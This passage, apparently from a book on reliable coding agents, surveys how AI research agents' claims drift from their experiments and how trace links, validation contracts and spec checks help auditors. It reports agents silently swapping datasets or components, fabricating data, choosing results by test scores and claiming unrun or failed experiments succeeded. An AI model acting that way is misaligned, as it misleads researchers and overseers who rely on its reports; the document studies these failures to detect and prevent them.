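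*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a technique that teams can use for datasets, which is to store a hash of the source material with the document that describes it. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the contents do. If the spec in the invented example had included the hash of the original test file, a script could have stopped the run when the agent substituted a new one. The same method works for a scoring script, but a changed hash shows only that the script is different, so someone still has to read it to find out whether the metric has changed.

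## How claims and experiments come apart in agent-run research

An outdated instruction file is wrong before the agent starts work, but mismatches can also arise during a study whose hypothesis, spec and code agreed at the start. Typically the agent meets an obstacle, changes the experiment to get past it, and then writes a report that still describes the original plan. Most documented cases come from general machine-learning research, whose experiments have the same parts as alignment experiments.

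### How an experiment changes during the work

While coding, an agent can turn a proposed addition to an existing model into a replacement for it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI-Scientist-v2, an open-source system that carries a study from idea to finished paper. The system proposed a plug-in for an existing model but built a separate model. The resulting score compares two models and doesn't measure what the plug-in would have added.

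XCientist, Wang and colleagues' own research system, made the same substitution in a traffic-forecasting study. The task was to add corrections to the forecasts of an established model, Graph WaveNet. The first version replaced Graph WaveNet, and the average error rose from 1.588 to 1.723. Later versions restored the model and changed only the corrections, and the last one lowered the error to 1.556. Anyone who took the first score as a test of adding corrections would have given up on an idea that later worked.

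An agent can also cut the data or the training without reporting it. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce published results, including those for PEGASUS, a text summarization model. PEGASUS depends on pretraining, a long first round of training on general text. The pretrained model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch with three passes over 50,000 examples. PEGASUS then scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, reversing the published ranking. The run tested how quickly an untrained network learns, so it couldn't show whether pretraining helps.

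An agent can reasonably cut an experiment down, as long as its report doesn't present the shorter version as the full experiment. The agents in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) run short trials, deliberately using less data and fewer training passes, to decide which candidate programs deserve a full run. Their selection accuracy was 78.5% with five minutes per trial and 84.0% with four hours.

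When a component fails, an agent may replace it with something trivial. Yu and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from passages it has looked up. The part that writes answers didn't compile, so the agent replaced it with an exact-match text lookup, which reached the expected scores without any training. In their appendix, however, they report that retrieval failed and the model answered from memory, so it is unclear whether the substitution happened.

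*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes an agent system for Earth science that, during early development, published invented lookup tables with high confidence and cited real datasets as their sources. The developers then banned synthetic substitutes. A tool that can't reach its real source must now return a failure that identifies what is missing.

Such substitutions seem to be common when data are missing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes SciIntegrity-Bench, a set of tasks in which the only correct answer is to admit failure. When the data were missing, all seven models made up data, differing only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the explicit pressure to complete the task made undisclosed fabrication much less common, but the models still made up the data.

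Finally, a report can credit one part of a system with an improvement that came from the whole system. In another XCientist study, neural networks solved heat equations by combining a broad solution with finer corrections. XCientist called the broad part essential because disabling it caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy. But the test only skipped training that part, so a random or frozen version still fed into the final answer. The test also altered the corrections. It therefore showed that the model does badly when the broad part is broken, but didn't measure how the model would do without that part.

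The traffic study shows how much a whole system's gain can exceed the contribution of one part. The complete system lowered the average error by 0.032. Removing its "coverage" step, which favors corrections that add something new to the original forecast, raised the error by only 0.0042, about an eighth of the gain. The rest came from other changes or from the parts working together.

### Claim drift and the audit rate

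Wang and colleagues define claim drift formally. A claim c has drifted at stage t of a study under this condition:

Driftₜ(c) ⇔ c ∈ Cₜ and r(c, Bₜ(c)) = 0 for at least one r ∈ Rₜ(c)

Here Cₜ is the set of claims accepted as supported at that stage of the study. Bₜ(c) is the evidence attributed to claim c, meaning its sources, design, code and results. Rₜ(c) is the set of relations that must hold for the claim as worded, and each relation r equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't.

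One broken relation is therefore enough to make a claim drift. A hypothesis or a withdrawn claim can't drift, because nobody presents it as supported. A claim also hasn't drifted if an agent replaces a model and updates both the method description and the conclusion. "The system reduced the error" requires less evidence than "the coverage step reduced the error", so a team can sometimes repair a claim by weakening it, without running a new experiment.

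| Relation | What must agree | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to idea | A statement about earlier work and what the cited source found, including its conditions | A finding from restricted conditions becomes the justification for a broader design |
| Idea to implementation | The design credited with a result and the code that produced it | AI-Scientist-v2 reported that a training adjustment helped on one task and hurt on two, but it had swapped the runs with and without the adjustment |
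| Experiment to claim | The conclusion and what the completed experiments can support | XCientist credited an adjustment with more stable training but had no comparison of stability |

An auditor may also be unable to decide because a record is missing. Wang and colleagues call such a claim unverifiable, and include it in their audit rate:

audit rate = (drifted claims + unverifiable claims) / all claims that require the relation

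One task was to design a memory system for language-model agents. On this task, AI-Scientist-v2 made 12 claims that depended on which code had run. None had drifted and five were unverifiable, so the combined rate of drifted and unverifiable claims was 41.7%. XCientist made 49 such claims. None had drifted and two were unverifiable, for a combined rate of 4.1%. The audit confirmed no mismatch in either system, so the whole difference comes from missing records.

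Two systems can also have the same rate of problem claims for different reasons. Of AI-Scientist-v2's 18 conclusions in traffic forecasting, two had drifted and one was unverifiable, a rate of 16.7%. XCientist had the same rate for its claims about earlier work in that task, with six problem claims out of 36, but all six were unverifiable. Someone would need to correct the report in the first case and look for sources in the second.

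### What the missing records were hiding

Wang and colleagues audited four research systems on three tasks: agent memory, traffic forecasting and heat equations. A language model extracted the main claims from each system's records, retrieved evidence within a fixed budget and judged each relation. Programs checked the quotations and recalculated numbers. The table totals the results across all tasks and relations. A claim can appear more than once if it requires more than one relation. The last three columns show the results after GPT-6 Astra reassessed the unverifiable records with web access and a wider search for evidence.

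| System | Claim records | Drifted | Unverifiable | Later supported | Later drifted | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 46 | 10 | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| XCientist | 362 | 3 | 26 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 706 | 17 | 198 | 135 | 35 | 28 |

The first audit confirmed a mismatch in 2.4% of the records and left 28.0% undecided. A high audit rate therefore mostly means that a reader can't check the claims, so AI-Scientist-v2's 41.7% is not the share of its claims that were false.

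Still, an unverifiable claim deserves less trust than a verified one. The wider search supported most of the 198 unverifiable claims but found 35 mismatches, twice as many as the first audit had confirmed in all 706 records. About 18% of them had drifted, compared with 3% of the records the first audit could decide. The true difference may be smaller, because GPT-6 Astra did not recheck the claims that the first audit had accepted.

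*FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, puts results that contradict the logs in the same category of integrity failure as results that reviewers can't trace to any file. This grouping is reasonable for deciding whether to rely on a paper, but it is less helpful to a team trying to fix one, because an untraceable result may be correct.

Human reviewers then checked 20 selected records and kept the automated label for 14. They found the missing evidence for five of the ten records labeled unverifiable. They also reversed one of the five drift verdicts, where the model had treated a sentence citing several papers together as attributing every feature to each paper. Because the reviewers could look beyond the evidence given to the model, 14 out of 20 doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

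The four remaining cases of drift varied in seriousness. In one, XCientist reported an improvement of 1.06% to 1.75% when the correct rounding was 1.05% to 1.76%. In another, which counts equally in the audit rate, AI-Scientist-v2 reported the training adjustment's effect backwards.

The review also showed that records linking a run to its code make a claim checkable. EvoScientist had kept copies of its source code with matching hashes, but no record linked each run to the code it used, so reviewers could not verify the claim. For an InternAgent-1.5 result, reviewers recovered run records that included the code's hash and used them to settle the claim. In the invented sycophancy example, the commit identifier in the log of run 12 also links the run to its code.

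XCientist had the lowest audit rate in all nine comparisons, but Wang and colleagues audited their own system with a method they designed. XCientist's records already linked selected ideas to experiment folders, while the other systems' records had to pass through adapters. Each system was also judged on its own claims, and XCientist's may have been easier to support. The results are good evidence that XCientist keeps more usable records, but weaker evidence that its research is more accurate. XCientist also did better in the wider search, which found drift in one of its 26 unverifiable records and 34 of the other systems' 172.

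### Validation contracts

XCientist tries to prevent drift with what Wang and colleagues call validation contracts. A contract lists a stage's goal and inputs, the folders the agent may change, the files it must produce and the condition for finishing. One agent does the work and a separate validator compares the files with the contract. A written summary of progress never counts as completion. If something is missing, the work goes back for repair, up to a fixed number of rounds.

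The stages cover preparation, coding, the main experiments and tests of individual components. The code must allow each component to be switched off or replaced, and the plan must contain exactly one test per component. XCientist also checks that the project doesn't depend on code outside its own folder, since otherwise nobody could reconstruct what ran. If XCientist reaches its limit before everything passes, it records that as the reason for stopping.

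In the invented example, if the contract required training on both halves of the dialogues, the validator could reject the run in which the agent dropped the half where the user is right. But if the contract required only training with method M, that run might well pass.

Contracts also don't guarantee that the required tests are run. In the memory task, XCientist's final design raised the score for agreement with reference answers from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% fewer tokens per question. Matched tests were unavailable for some of the design's components, so Wang and colleagues limited their conclusion to the design as a whole. They also never ran XCientist without the contracts, so its lower audit rate could instead come from its evidence graph, a database that stores passages, methods and test conditions from about 50,000 papers.

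### Thirty reproductions under audit

Yu and colleagues built a similar system, ABE-Ralph, for reproducing published papers. Reproduction makes auditing easier because the paper already gives the method to use and the approximate result to expect. Before any coding starts, ABE-Ralph creates a structured file listing the paper's claims, datasets, baselines (older methods for comparison), required components, expected scores and computing budget.

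The agent then works through eight main steps, including finding the real datasets, planning the code, trying it on 5 to 10 samples, running the full experiment and comparing the results with the file. The rules limit how the agent may respond to a crash. If the program runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink them from 256 to 64 pixels on a side.

ABE-Ralph's design includes three checks. The numerical check tests whether the method's score differs from the baseline's in the same direction as in the paper, and whether the relative error |m − m*| / |m*| between its score m and the published score m* is below a set tolerance. In the semantic check, a language model compares the claims with the experiment report. The structural check tests whether the code contains the required components.

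Yu and colleagues ran 30 reproductions in 12 areas of machine learning. They report an execution rate of 93%, but only 13 runs (43%) had none of the failures they checked for. The other 17 had 33 failures in total.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent ran 4 of 12 planned conditions for DDIM, an image generator |
| Undisclosed change to the protocol | 6 | All nine continuous-control runs of PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, crashed, but the report claimed success based on a simpler task |
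| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | The agent tested BERT on tasks it had chosen itself |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | An image model that needs large-scale pretraining lost to older networks without it |
| Results under unexpected names | 2 | The results file said "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

Five of the 17 runs were fairly harmless, since the paper's case list shows only missing parts or misnamed files for them. The other 12, or 40% of all runs, changed the method or protocol, left out a core comparison, or reversed the conclusion. Tight budgets probably caused many of the incomplete experiments. The only budget that Yu and colleagues print in full allows 18 hours on a laptop graphics card.

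The PPO report is the clearest case of claim drift, because its claim contradicts the log. The image model's worse result is harder to interpret, because code can work correctly and still give the wrong impression of a method that helps only at a larger scale.

Yu and colleagues removed each check in turn to see which mattered. With all the checks in place, ABE-Ralph's average score was 44.2. It fell by 5.5 points without the semantic check, 1.6 without the structural check and 0.7 without the numerical check. They conclude that checking numbers alone is a poor safeguard, since an agent can reach a plausible score by a shortcut.

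That may be right, but this test is weak support for it. In the appendix's pseudocode, the numerical check only looks for the expected dataset and method names in the results file. It doesn't compare the scores, and its outcome doesn't affect the final verdict. The check described in the paper's main text is therefore different from the one in its appendix, and ABE-Ralph is supposed to catch this kind of mismatch.

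ABE-Ralph's structural check also needs a published method to compare against, so its mode for new discoveries skips the check. An alignment team testing a new hypothesis would have to list the required components itself.

### Earlier findings and what has changed

Two studies from 2025 had already found many of these problems in weaker agents. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, AI-Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. They invented a task of sorting sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so the systems couldn't have seen the answers in training.

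Researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to find out whether two AI research systems trained on test data. A method that didn't train on that data should then score no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. AI-Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97.5% in another. It had replaced the supplied dataset with a smaller or synthetic one, rather than looking at the test data. The two systems replaced datasets in 7 of 40 runs overall, and the finished papers often failed to mention it.

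Both systems also used test results to decide which experiment to report. When Luo and colleagues gave AI-Scientist-v2 sets of five candidate experiments, it chose the one with the best training and validation results 82.0% of the time. After they reversed only the test scores, it chose that candidate 31.5% of the time, and the rate at which it chose the worst candidate rose from 0% to 49.0%.

In the invented example, this would be like trying five versions of method M on the 500 held-out prompts and reporting the best result. The reported rate would match the code and reproduce exactly, but it would probably be too optimistic, because the best result would partly reflect luck on those prompts.

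Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect such flaws in 800 cases. Half of the cases contained a flaw, and the researchers had planted some of these themselves. With only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, though it still reported a flaw in 30% of the clean cases. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), from the same group, gives newer figures of 53.7% with only the paper and 81.5% with the logs and code.

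In the other early study, *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents often failed to complete an experiment. The study gave them a research question, an outline of the method and partial code for each of 461 tasks drawn from 51 published papers. The best agent got everything right, with code that ran, in 0.5% of the tasks checked. The most common coding failure was a missing essential component, at 39.7%.

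The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 21.0% on its conclusions but only 2.9% on having code that was both correct and runnable. Kon and colleagues note that agents often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment. Grading only the conclusions would have given agents credit for experiments they had not done.

Agents are now much more capable, and the best ones report their work more honestly. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open research problems based on 15 papers and checked the integrity of all 135 submissions. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of the 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six never passed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found that in most of the 114 failures, the agent claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted the records. The tasks are too different from those in EXP-Bench to compare the rates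 directly.

Record keeping has improved less. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records were missing or inadequate, such as a plan dated before the test runs or a training log for each random seed. Only seven submissions had adequate records, so at least 14 of the 21 that passed the integrity checks lacked them.

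## What trace links between requirements and code achieve and cost

Some agents' projects lack records of how their artifacts are connected. EvoScientist, for example, kept copies of its source code but no record of which copy each run used. Software engineers call a recorded connection between two artifacts a trace link. For decades they have studied trace links between requirements, which state what a program must do, and the code that implements them.

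### Back to the origin and forward to the code

Gotel and Finkelstein, in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), defined requirements traceability as the ability to trace a requirement from its origins to the finished system and back. They spent a year studying more than 100 practitioners through focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation, and reviewed over 100 tools.

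Requirements traceability runs in two directions from the point where a requirement enters the specification. Tracing backward leads to the people, discussions and earlier documents that the requirement came from, while tracing forward leads through the design and code to the finished system. In a research project, tracing backward leads from the spec to the hypothesis and the reasons for testing it in a particular way.

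Most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from difficulty tracing requirements back to their origins. Existing tools mainly supported tracing forward from the specification, which they treated as given. People who wanted to change a requirement therefore often had to reconstruct how it had come about, which took a lot of work and led to errors. They also relied on asking colleagues, because some of the information was always out of date, undocumented or inaccessible. Asking helps much less when an agent made the decision in a session that has since ended.

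A trace matrix is a table of these links, with requirements in the rows and artifacts in the columns. The one below covers the invented sycophancy experiment and also has a column for the origin of each requirement.

| Requirement in the spec | Origin | Training script | Scoring script | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on dialogues in which the user is wrong | Hypothesis that M teaches the model to keep correct answers | Yes | | |
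| Train on dialogues in which the user is right | Worry that the model will refuse valid corrections | Yes | | |
| Test on 500 held-out prompts | Need to measure the effect on unseen prompts | | | Yes |
| Score a prompt as sycophantic if the model abandons a correct answer | Definition in the research note | | Yes | |

A row with no link is a requirement that nobody has implemented, and a file that no row links to may be code that nobody asked for. For example, if the agent drops the dialogues in which the user is right and updates the matrix to match, the second row no longer has a link, and the origin column shows why the omission matters.

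If the agent doesn't update the matrix, the row still points to the training script. The script exists and still trains on dialogues, so the link looks fine. A reader will find the omission by following the link and reading the script, but not by only counting filled rows. Trace links help people find the code that a claim depends on, but someone still has to compare the two.

### Recovering missing links

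Few projects have a complete matrix, so researchers have tried to reconstruct the links afterward. *R2Code* (2026) formally defines the task as taking requirements R = {r₁, …, rₘ} and pieces of code C = {c₁, …, cₙ} and finding a set of links L ⊆ R × C that is as close as possible to the true set L*. A project with 200 requirements and 500 files has 100,000 possible links, too many for a person to check one by one.

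In *Recovering Traceability Links Between Code and Documentation*, Antoniol, Canfora and De Lucia (2025) look back on the method they helped introduce in 2002. It used techniques from information retrieval, the field behind search engines, and relied on programmers choosing meaningful names. If a requirement mentions prompts and scores, the code that implements it probably contains those words too.

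In the standard vector version, a program first breaks every requirement and file into words. It splits a name such as `heldOutPrompts` into its parts and discards words such as "the". Each text then becomes a vector, a list of numbers with one weight per term. A common choice of weight is

weight of term t in a text = (count of t in the text) × log(N / nₜ)

where N is the number of texts and nₜ is the number that contain the term. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero because it doesn't help to tell them apart.

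The program next scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(r, c) = Σₜ rₜcₜ / (√(Σₜ rₜ²) × √(Σₜ cₜ²))

With weights like these, the score is 0 if the texts share no weighted terms and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. For example, for the terms "dialogue", "prompt" and "score", the scoring requirement might have the weights (0, 2, 1), the scoring script (0, 1, 2) and the training script (2, 1, 0). Each vector has length √5, so the requirement scores 4/5 = 0.8 with the scoring script and 2/5 = 0.4 with the training script. If the team sets the threshold at 0.5, the program proposes only the link to the scoring script, and a person then confirms or rejects it.

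The method fails when the two texts describe the same thing in different words. For example, if the configuration file identifies the held-out prompts only as `eval_v2.json`, it shares no terms with the requirement and scores zero, although the link is real.

The matrix above has 12 possible links, of which 4 are real. Suppose a tool returns 6 links and 3 of them are correct. Its precision is 3/6, or 50%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. The person checking the list can reject the three false links in a few minutes. Finding the missing real link is harder, because they have to read the six pairs the tool left out.

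For this reason, researchers often give recall more weight than precision. One common measure is the F2 score, 5PR / (4P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. In the example it is about 0.68.

### Recovery with language models

A language model can identify "the share of answers a model abandons" as a possible meaning of `flip_rate` in a script. This helps with the vocabulary problem, but link recovery remains unreliable. *Natural Language–Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro information beyond the wording of the two texts. Across twelve open-source projects, Gemini's average F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 8.84% higher than the best earlier method's.

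*TraceLLM* (2026) reports recall of about 60% to 70% and F2 scores of about 0.6 to 0.7, close to the figures in the invented example. It concludes that the method isn't accurate enough to use without human oversight, and presents it as a way to narrow down what an analyst has to read.

Many systems use a quick search to select candidate links and then ask a language model to judge them. Any link that the search discards is lost, however good the model is. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) introduces TRACER, an agent that avoids this limit by considering all of a project's source files. Its recall was 32.6 percentage points above the highest the search step would have allowed on iTrust, a medical-records program, and 6.8 points above it on another program, eTour.

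The gain in recall came with more false links. A second system, which corrects its own answers, raised average precision by 9.1 points, but neither system's average precision exceeded 36%. If a project has 100 real links and a tool finds 80 of them at 36% precision, it returns about 222 candidates, and someone has to reject 142 of them. That may be acceptable for a one-time audit of an important project, but it is a lot of work to repeat after every change.

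Links back to a requirement's origins are harder to evaluate. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) used language models to match project goals and GitHub issues with discussions on Zulip, a chat platform. The paper reports how many of the top five suggestions were correct, but not recall, because nobody had a complete list of the true links. A research team that tried to recover the origins of its specs from old agent sessions could likewise check the links it found but wouldn't know how many it had missed.

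*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all these methods recover links after the fact, and proposes building the links into the code itself. When a link is recorded matters even more for research than for ordinary software. A tool that compares wording can identify the script that probably produced a result, but it can't show which version ran, or whether the script ran at all, so the program has to record that during the run.

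### Evidence that links help

The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, summarized in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015). The 71 participants redid real maintenance tasks on two programs that other people had written. They had trace links for only half of the tasks.

The software company itemis describes the setup in *benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems*. The programs were iTrust and GanttProject (a project-scheduling tool), with four tasks for each. The GanttProject tasks were unedited bug reports, and the iTrust tasks came from changes between versions of its specification. The links appeared in a separate window, and clicking one opened the source file with the relevant part highlighted. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, and a solution could count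 as correct even if it differed from the original developers'.

Over 461 completed tasks, participants averaged 678 seconds per task with links and 889 seconds without, a 24% reduction. They solved 74% of the tasks correctly with links and 50% without. This is a large increase of 24 percentage points, or about 50% in relative terms, which is the figure Mäder's summary gives.

The experiment measured the benefit of links that someone else had already made. Each task took 211 seconds less with them, so an hour spent creating links would save as much time as it took after about 17 such tasks, or be worthwhile sooner if the team also values the additional correct solutions. The comparison doesn't show what happens when links are wrong or outdated. Some participants said the links were occasionally confusing and asked for comments explaining them.

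Like these participants, people who check an agent's repository have to find their way around code they didn't write, so the result is fairly good evidence that links would help them find the relevant script. It is weaker evidence that they would then judge a research claim correctly, because none of the tasks involved doing that.

Patrick Rempel and Mäder then studied medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing links supported a particular development activity and compared this with the component's defect count. Mäder reports that traceability significantly affected the defect rate and interprets this as an improvement in quality, but the summary doesn't include the size of the effect.

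This study covers real development, including links the projects made themselves, but it can't separate the effect of the links from other differences. Careful developers may keep better links and also write better code. Simple components may be easier to link and also less likely to contain defects. The experiment avoids this problem because the same participants worked with and without links.

*When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes how researchers tried to investigate software-quality problems at a telecommunications company and failed because the links they needed between artifacts were missing. Missing links could also stop an auditor from finding out which experiments support a safety claim, even if every experiment was sound.

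### Why projects neglect links

Gotel and Finkelstein noticed an "imbalance between the work involved and benefits gained". The people who could record a requirement's history saw the work as an optional extra, and those who needed the history later couldn't say in advance what they would want to know.

Almost thirty years later, *Why don't we trace?* (Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz, 2023) reported much the same problem, based on a survey of 55 software practitioners and interviews with 14. Of those who answered each question, 86% agreed that traceability is important and 80% saw its cost as the main obstacle to doing more of it, but only 37% thought the cost exceeded the benefit. The survey respondents probably view traceability more favorably than most developers, since 47 of the 55 already used it at least sometimes.

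The interviews help explain why people who consider links worthwhile may still not make them. One product owner said that those who benefit from links mostly don't bear the costs, and described being one of the few employees who experienced both. Another interviewee called the benefits "minimal, or unknown right now" and the costs much more apparent. A third, who develops cheap, small-scale software, said clients had never heard of traceability and would never pay for it.

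Links also need maintenance. Ruiz and colleagues note that links made by hand often go out of date quickly. If a developer renames a file, the link breaks, and a simple check can find the broken link. If the developer changes what the file does, the link still works but may no longer be correct. A team could store a hash of the requirement and of the code with each link, and flag the link for review when either hash changes. As with hashes of datasets, someone would still have to judge whether the link is now wrong.

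In some industries, developers have to keep trace links whether or not they expect to benefit. According to *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016), the general safety standard IEC 61508 explicitly requires traceability, as do DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. The links support a safety case, an argument that a system is safe to use. A developer can use them to show where each safety requirement came from and that the finished system implements and satisfies it.

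Requiring traceability doesn't guarantee good links. Rempel cites an analysis of the traceability information that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. Every company tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links and links too coarse or too fine to explain. Rempel attributes many such problems to teams adding links as an afterthought. An alignment team that reconstructs its links just before a deployment review would probably make similar mistakes.

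Certification also creates what Rempel calls the "Big Freeze" problem, in which assessing a product costs so much that developers become reluctant to change it afterward. Research code changes too often to be assessed this way, so a research team would need checks that take little enough effort to run after each change.

### Whether agents change the balance

An agent implementing a requirement can link it to the code with very little extra work, because it usually already has both in its context. The benefit also comes sooner, because the next session can use the link immediately. The same team runs both sessions, so the old split between those who record links and those who benefit from them matters less.

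Agents don't seem to do this by default. In the study of pull requests, they usually changed code without changing any documentation file, and in the study of instruction files, they never corrected a stale instruction in 732 runs. A team would have to make the link part of the task and reject work that lacks it, as XCientist's contracts do for other records.

Cheap links also don't remove the need to check them, and agents produce far more work to check. Gholinejad describes the problem with a simple model. Suppose agents make r changes a week and each change relies on k recorded facts about the project, which could include trace links. Each fact has a probability s of being stale. People can review c changes a week and catch a change based on stale information with probability d. The number of such changes that escape review each week is

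escaped changes = r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (1 − ρd), where ρ = min(1, c/r)

The first bracket is the chance that at least one of the k facts is stale, and ρ is the share of changes that people review. With Gholinejad's illustrative values of k = 5, s = 5% and d = 80%, about 23% of changes rely on a stale fact. A team that makes 100 changes a week and can review all of them would miss about 5 of these changes each week.

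| Changes per week | Stale facts | Review | Escaped changes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | People check all 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5% | People check 100 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 1% | People check 100 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 5% | An automatic check covers all 1,000 and catches 90% | 23 |

When output rises tenfold but review capacity doesn't, 46 times as many changes escape. Keeping the records current prevents most of these escapes, and automatic checks prevent more.

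These numbers illustrate the model and are not measurements. The model treats stale facts as independent, but they probably cluster in neglected parts of a project, and a change based on a stale fact may still be correct. Gholinejad also develops a tool for this kind of checking and reports no measured effect for it. The general point is still plausible, and it applies to trace links. An automatic check that compares code with an outdated requirement may approve the wrong code, so a team has to keep the requirements current before it can rely on the check.

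Agents could also confirm links, as people do now. Self-correction has improved link recovery, which suggests that a second check removes some false links. But at the precision reported so far, a person would still have to check any link that supports an important claim.

### When the requirement is a hypothesis

Much of this also applies to research. An experiment's spec contains ordinary requirements, such as training on both halves of the dialogues, and a team can link them to code as a software developer would. Failing to implement such a requirement is a defect unless the team decides to change the plan and records the change.

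A hypothesis differs from a requirement because it can turn out false without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose the team follows its spec exactly and method M lowers the sycophancy rate only from 40% to 39%. Every row of the trace matrix has a correct link, but the experiment gives little support to the hypothesis, so the team can reasonably abandon it. A tool that treated every unsupported hypothesis as an unfinished requirement would encourage an agent to keep adjusting the experiment until it got the expected answer.

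The trace links for an abandoned hypothesis are still worth keeping, along with the date and reason it was abandoned. If the team tried five versions of M and deleted the links for the four that failed, the successful one would look like the only attempt. Gotel and Finkelstein found this backward direction of tracing the most neglected, and here it affects how strong the evidence is.

In ordinary software, the chain of links can end at the code and its tests, but research also needs links from the code to a particular run and from that run to the sentence in the report. The matrix above would be the same whether the 25% in the draft came from run 9, with its faulty scoring script, or from a run of the corrected code. To distinguish these cases, the team would have to add the commit and run number behind each reported figure.

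## Fixing the hypothesis and the specification before a run

A reader can follow a trace link from a claim to the code and run behind it. To judge the claim, the reader also needs to know what the team planned and expected before it saw the result.

Many specs only describe an experiment. An agent reads the spec and writes the code, and nobody compares the two afterward. A spec binds the experiment if someone writes it before the run, a program or person then compares it with what ran, and a mismatch stops the run or keeps its result out of the report. XCientist's validation contracts work this way. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, similarly recommends that a repository contain tests that fail when code breaks a documented design rule. Without them, a new agent session may make a different design choice and its output may still pass every other test.

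### Comparing the intended structure with the code

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, developed a way to compare a design with a large program without reading all of the program. It has four steps:

1. An engineer lists the main parts of the system and which parts should use which others.
2. The engineer maps source files to those parts, usually with patterns. For example, every file with "pager" in its name belongs to the part called Pager.
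3. A tool extracts the actual connections from the code, such as which function calls which.
4. The tool translates these into connections between parts and compares them with the engineer's list.

Let H be the set of intended connections, S the set of connections extracted from the code, and map(a) the set of parts to which a piece of code a belongs. Then

M = the union of map(a) × map(b) over all (a, b) in S

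agreements = H ∩ M, divergences = M \ H, absences = H \ M

A divergence is a connection in the code that the engineer did not list, and an absence is a listed connection that the code lacks. Murphy and colleagues call a listed connection that the code does contain a "convergence".

In one test, a developer who knew other Unix memory systems used the method on NetBSD, which had about 250,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. The tool extracted more than 15,000 calls, and a seven-line mapping covered the parts of interest. Within twenty seconds, the tool showed that the file system called the pager, which the developer had not expected. The developer concluded that the file system contained optimizations that relied on information from the pager, so the mistake was in the expectation rather than the code.

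A detailed comparison takes more work. An engineer at Microsoft spent four weeks on one for Excel and wrote almost 1,000 mapping entries. But Murphy (1996) notes in *The Software Reflexion Model Technique* that engineers can start with a rough mapping and cover only the parts they need.

Here is how the comparison might look for the invented sycophancy experiment, if the tool extracted which files each script reads.

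| Connection | In the spec | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training script reads dialogues in which the user is wrong | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Training script reads dialogues in which the user is right | Yes | No | Absence |
| Script that builds the test file reads the public collection behind the training data | No | Yes | Divergence |

This would catch the likely source of the contaminated test prompts. It would also catch the missing half of the dialogues, but only if the two halves were in separate files. If one file held both and the script skipped some of its rows, the connection would still be there, so the method would miss the omission. It would also miss a changed scoring rule, because it compares structure, not behavior.

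The method also doesn't specify what to do about a mismatch. *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997) was meant to help engineers exploit drift rather than remove it. To make a spec binding, a team has to add a rule that a mismatch blocks the work.

### Specs that stay with the code

*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) adds such a rule for software that agents write. Its method is "spec-anchored", the software consultant Birgitta Böckeler's term for development in which the spec stays in the repository and the team keeps it consistent with the code. In spec-first development, by contrast, the spec guides the first version and is then no longer used. In spec-as-source development, a tool generates the code from the spec.

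Each part of the system has one spec file. It lists what other parts may rely on (the contract), the tests the part must pass, the other parts it may use, and its source files. The engine builds one graph from the spec files and another from the code's imports. It then compares the two, an idea Grabowski takes from reflexion models.

The engine blocks a merge if code uses another part without declaring it, or if a source file belongs to no part. It only warns if a spec declares a connection that the code lacks or describes behavior that no test covers. An agent that changes the code must update the spec in the same commit, and a person reviews only changes to the contract.

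A research team would need stricter rules. Even if the engine tracked data files, it would only warn about the missing half of the dialogues in the invented example, because it treats absences as warnings. Under the same-commit rule, an agent that drops half of the dialogues could also edit the spec to match, and the records would then consistently describe an experiment that nobody had chosen to run. A person therefore has to approve any change to the training data, the test or the metric.

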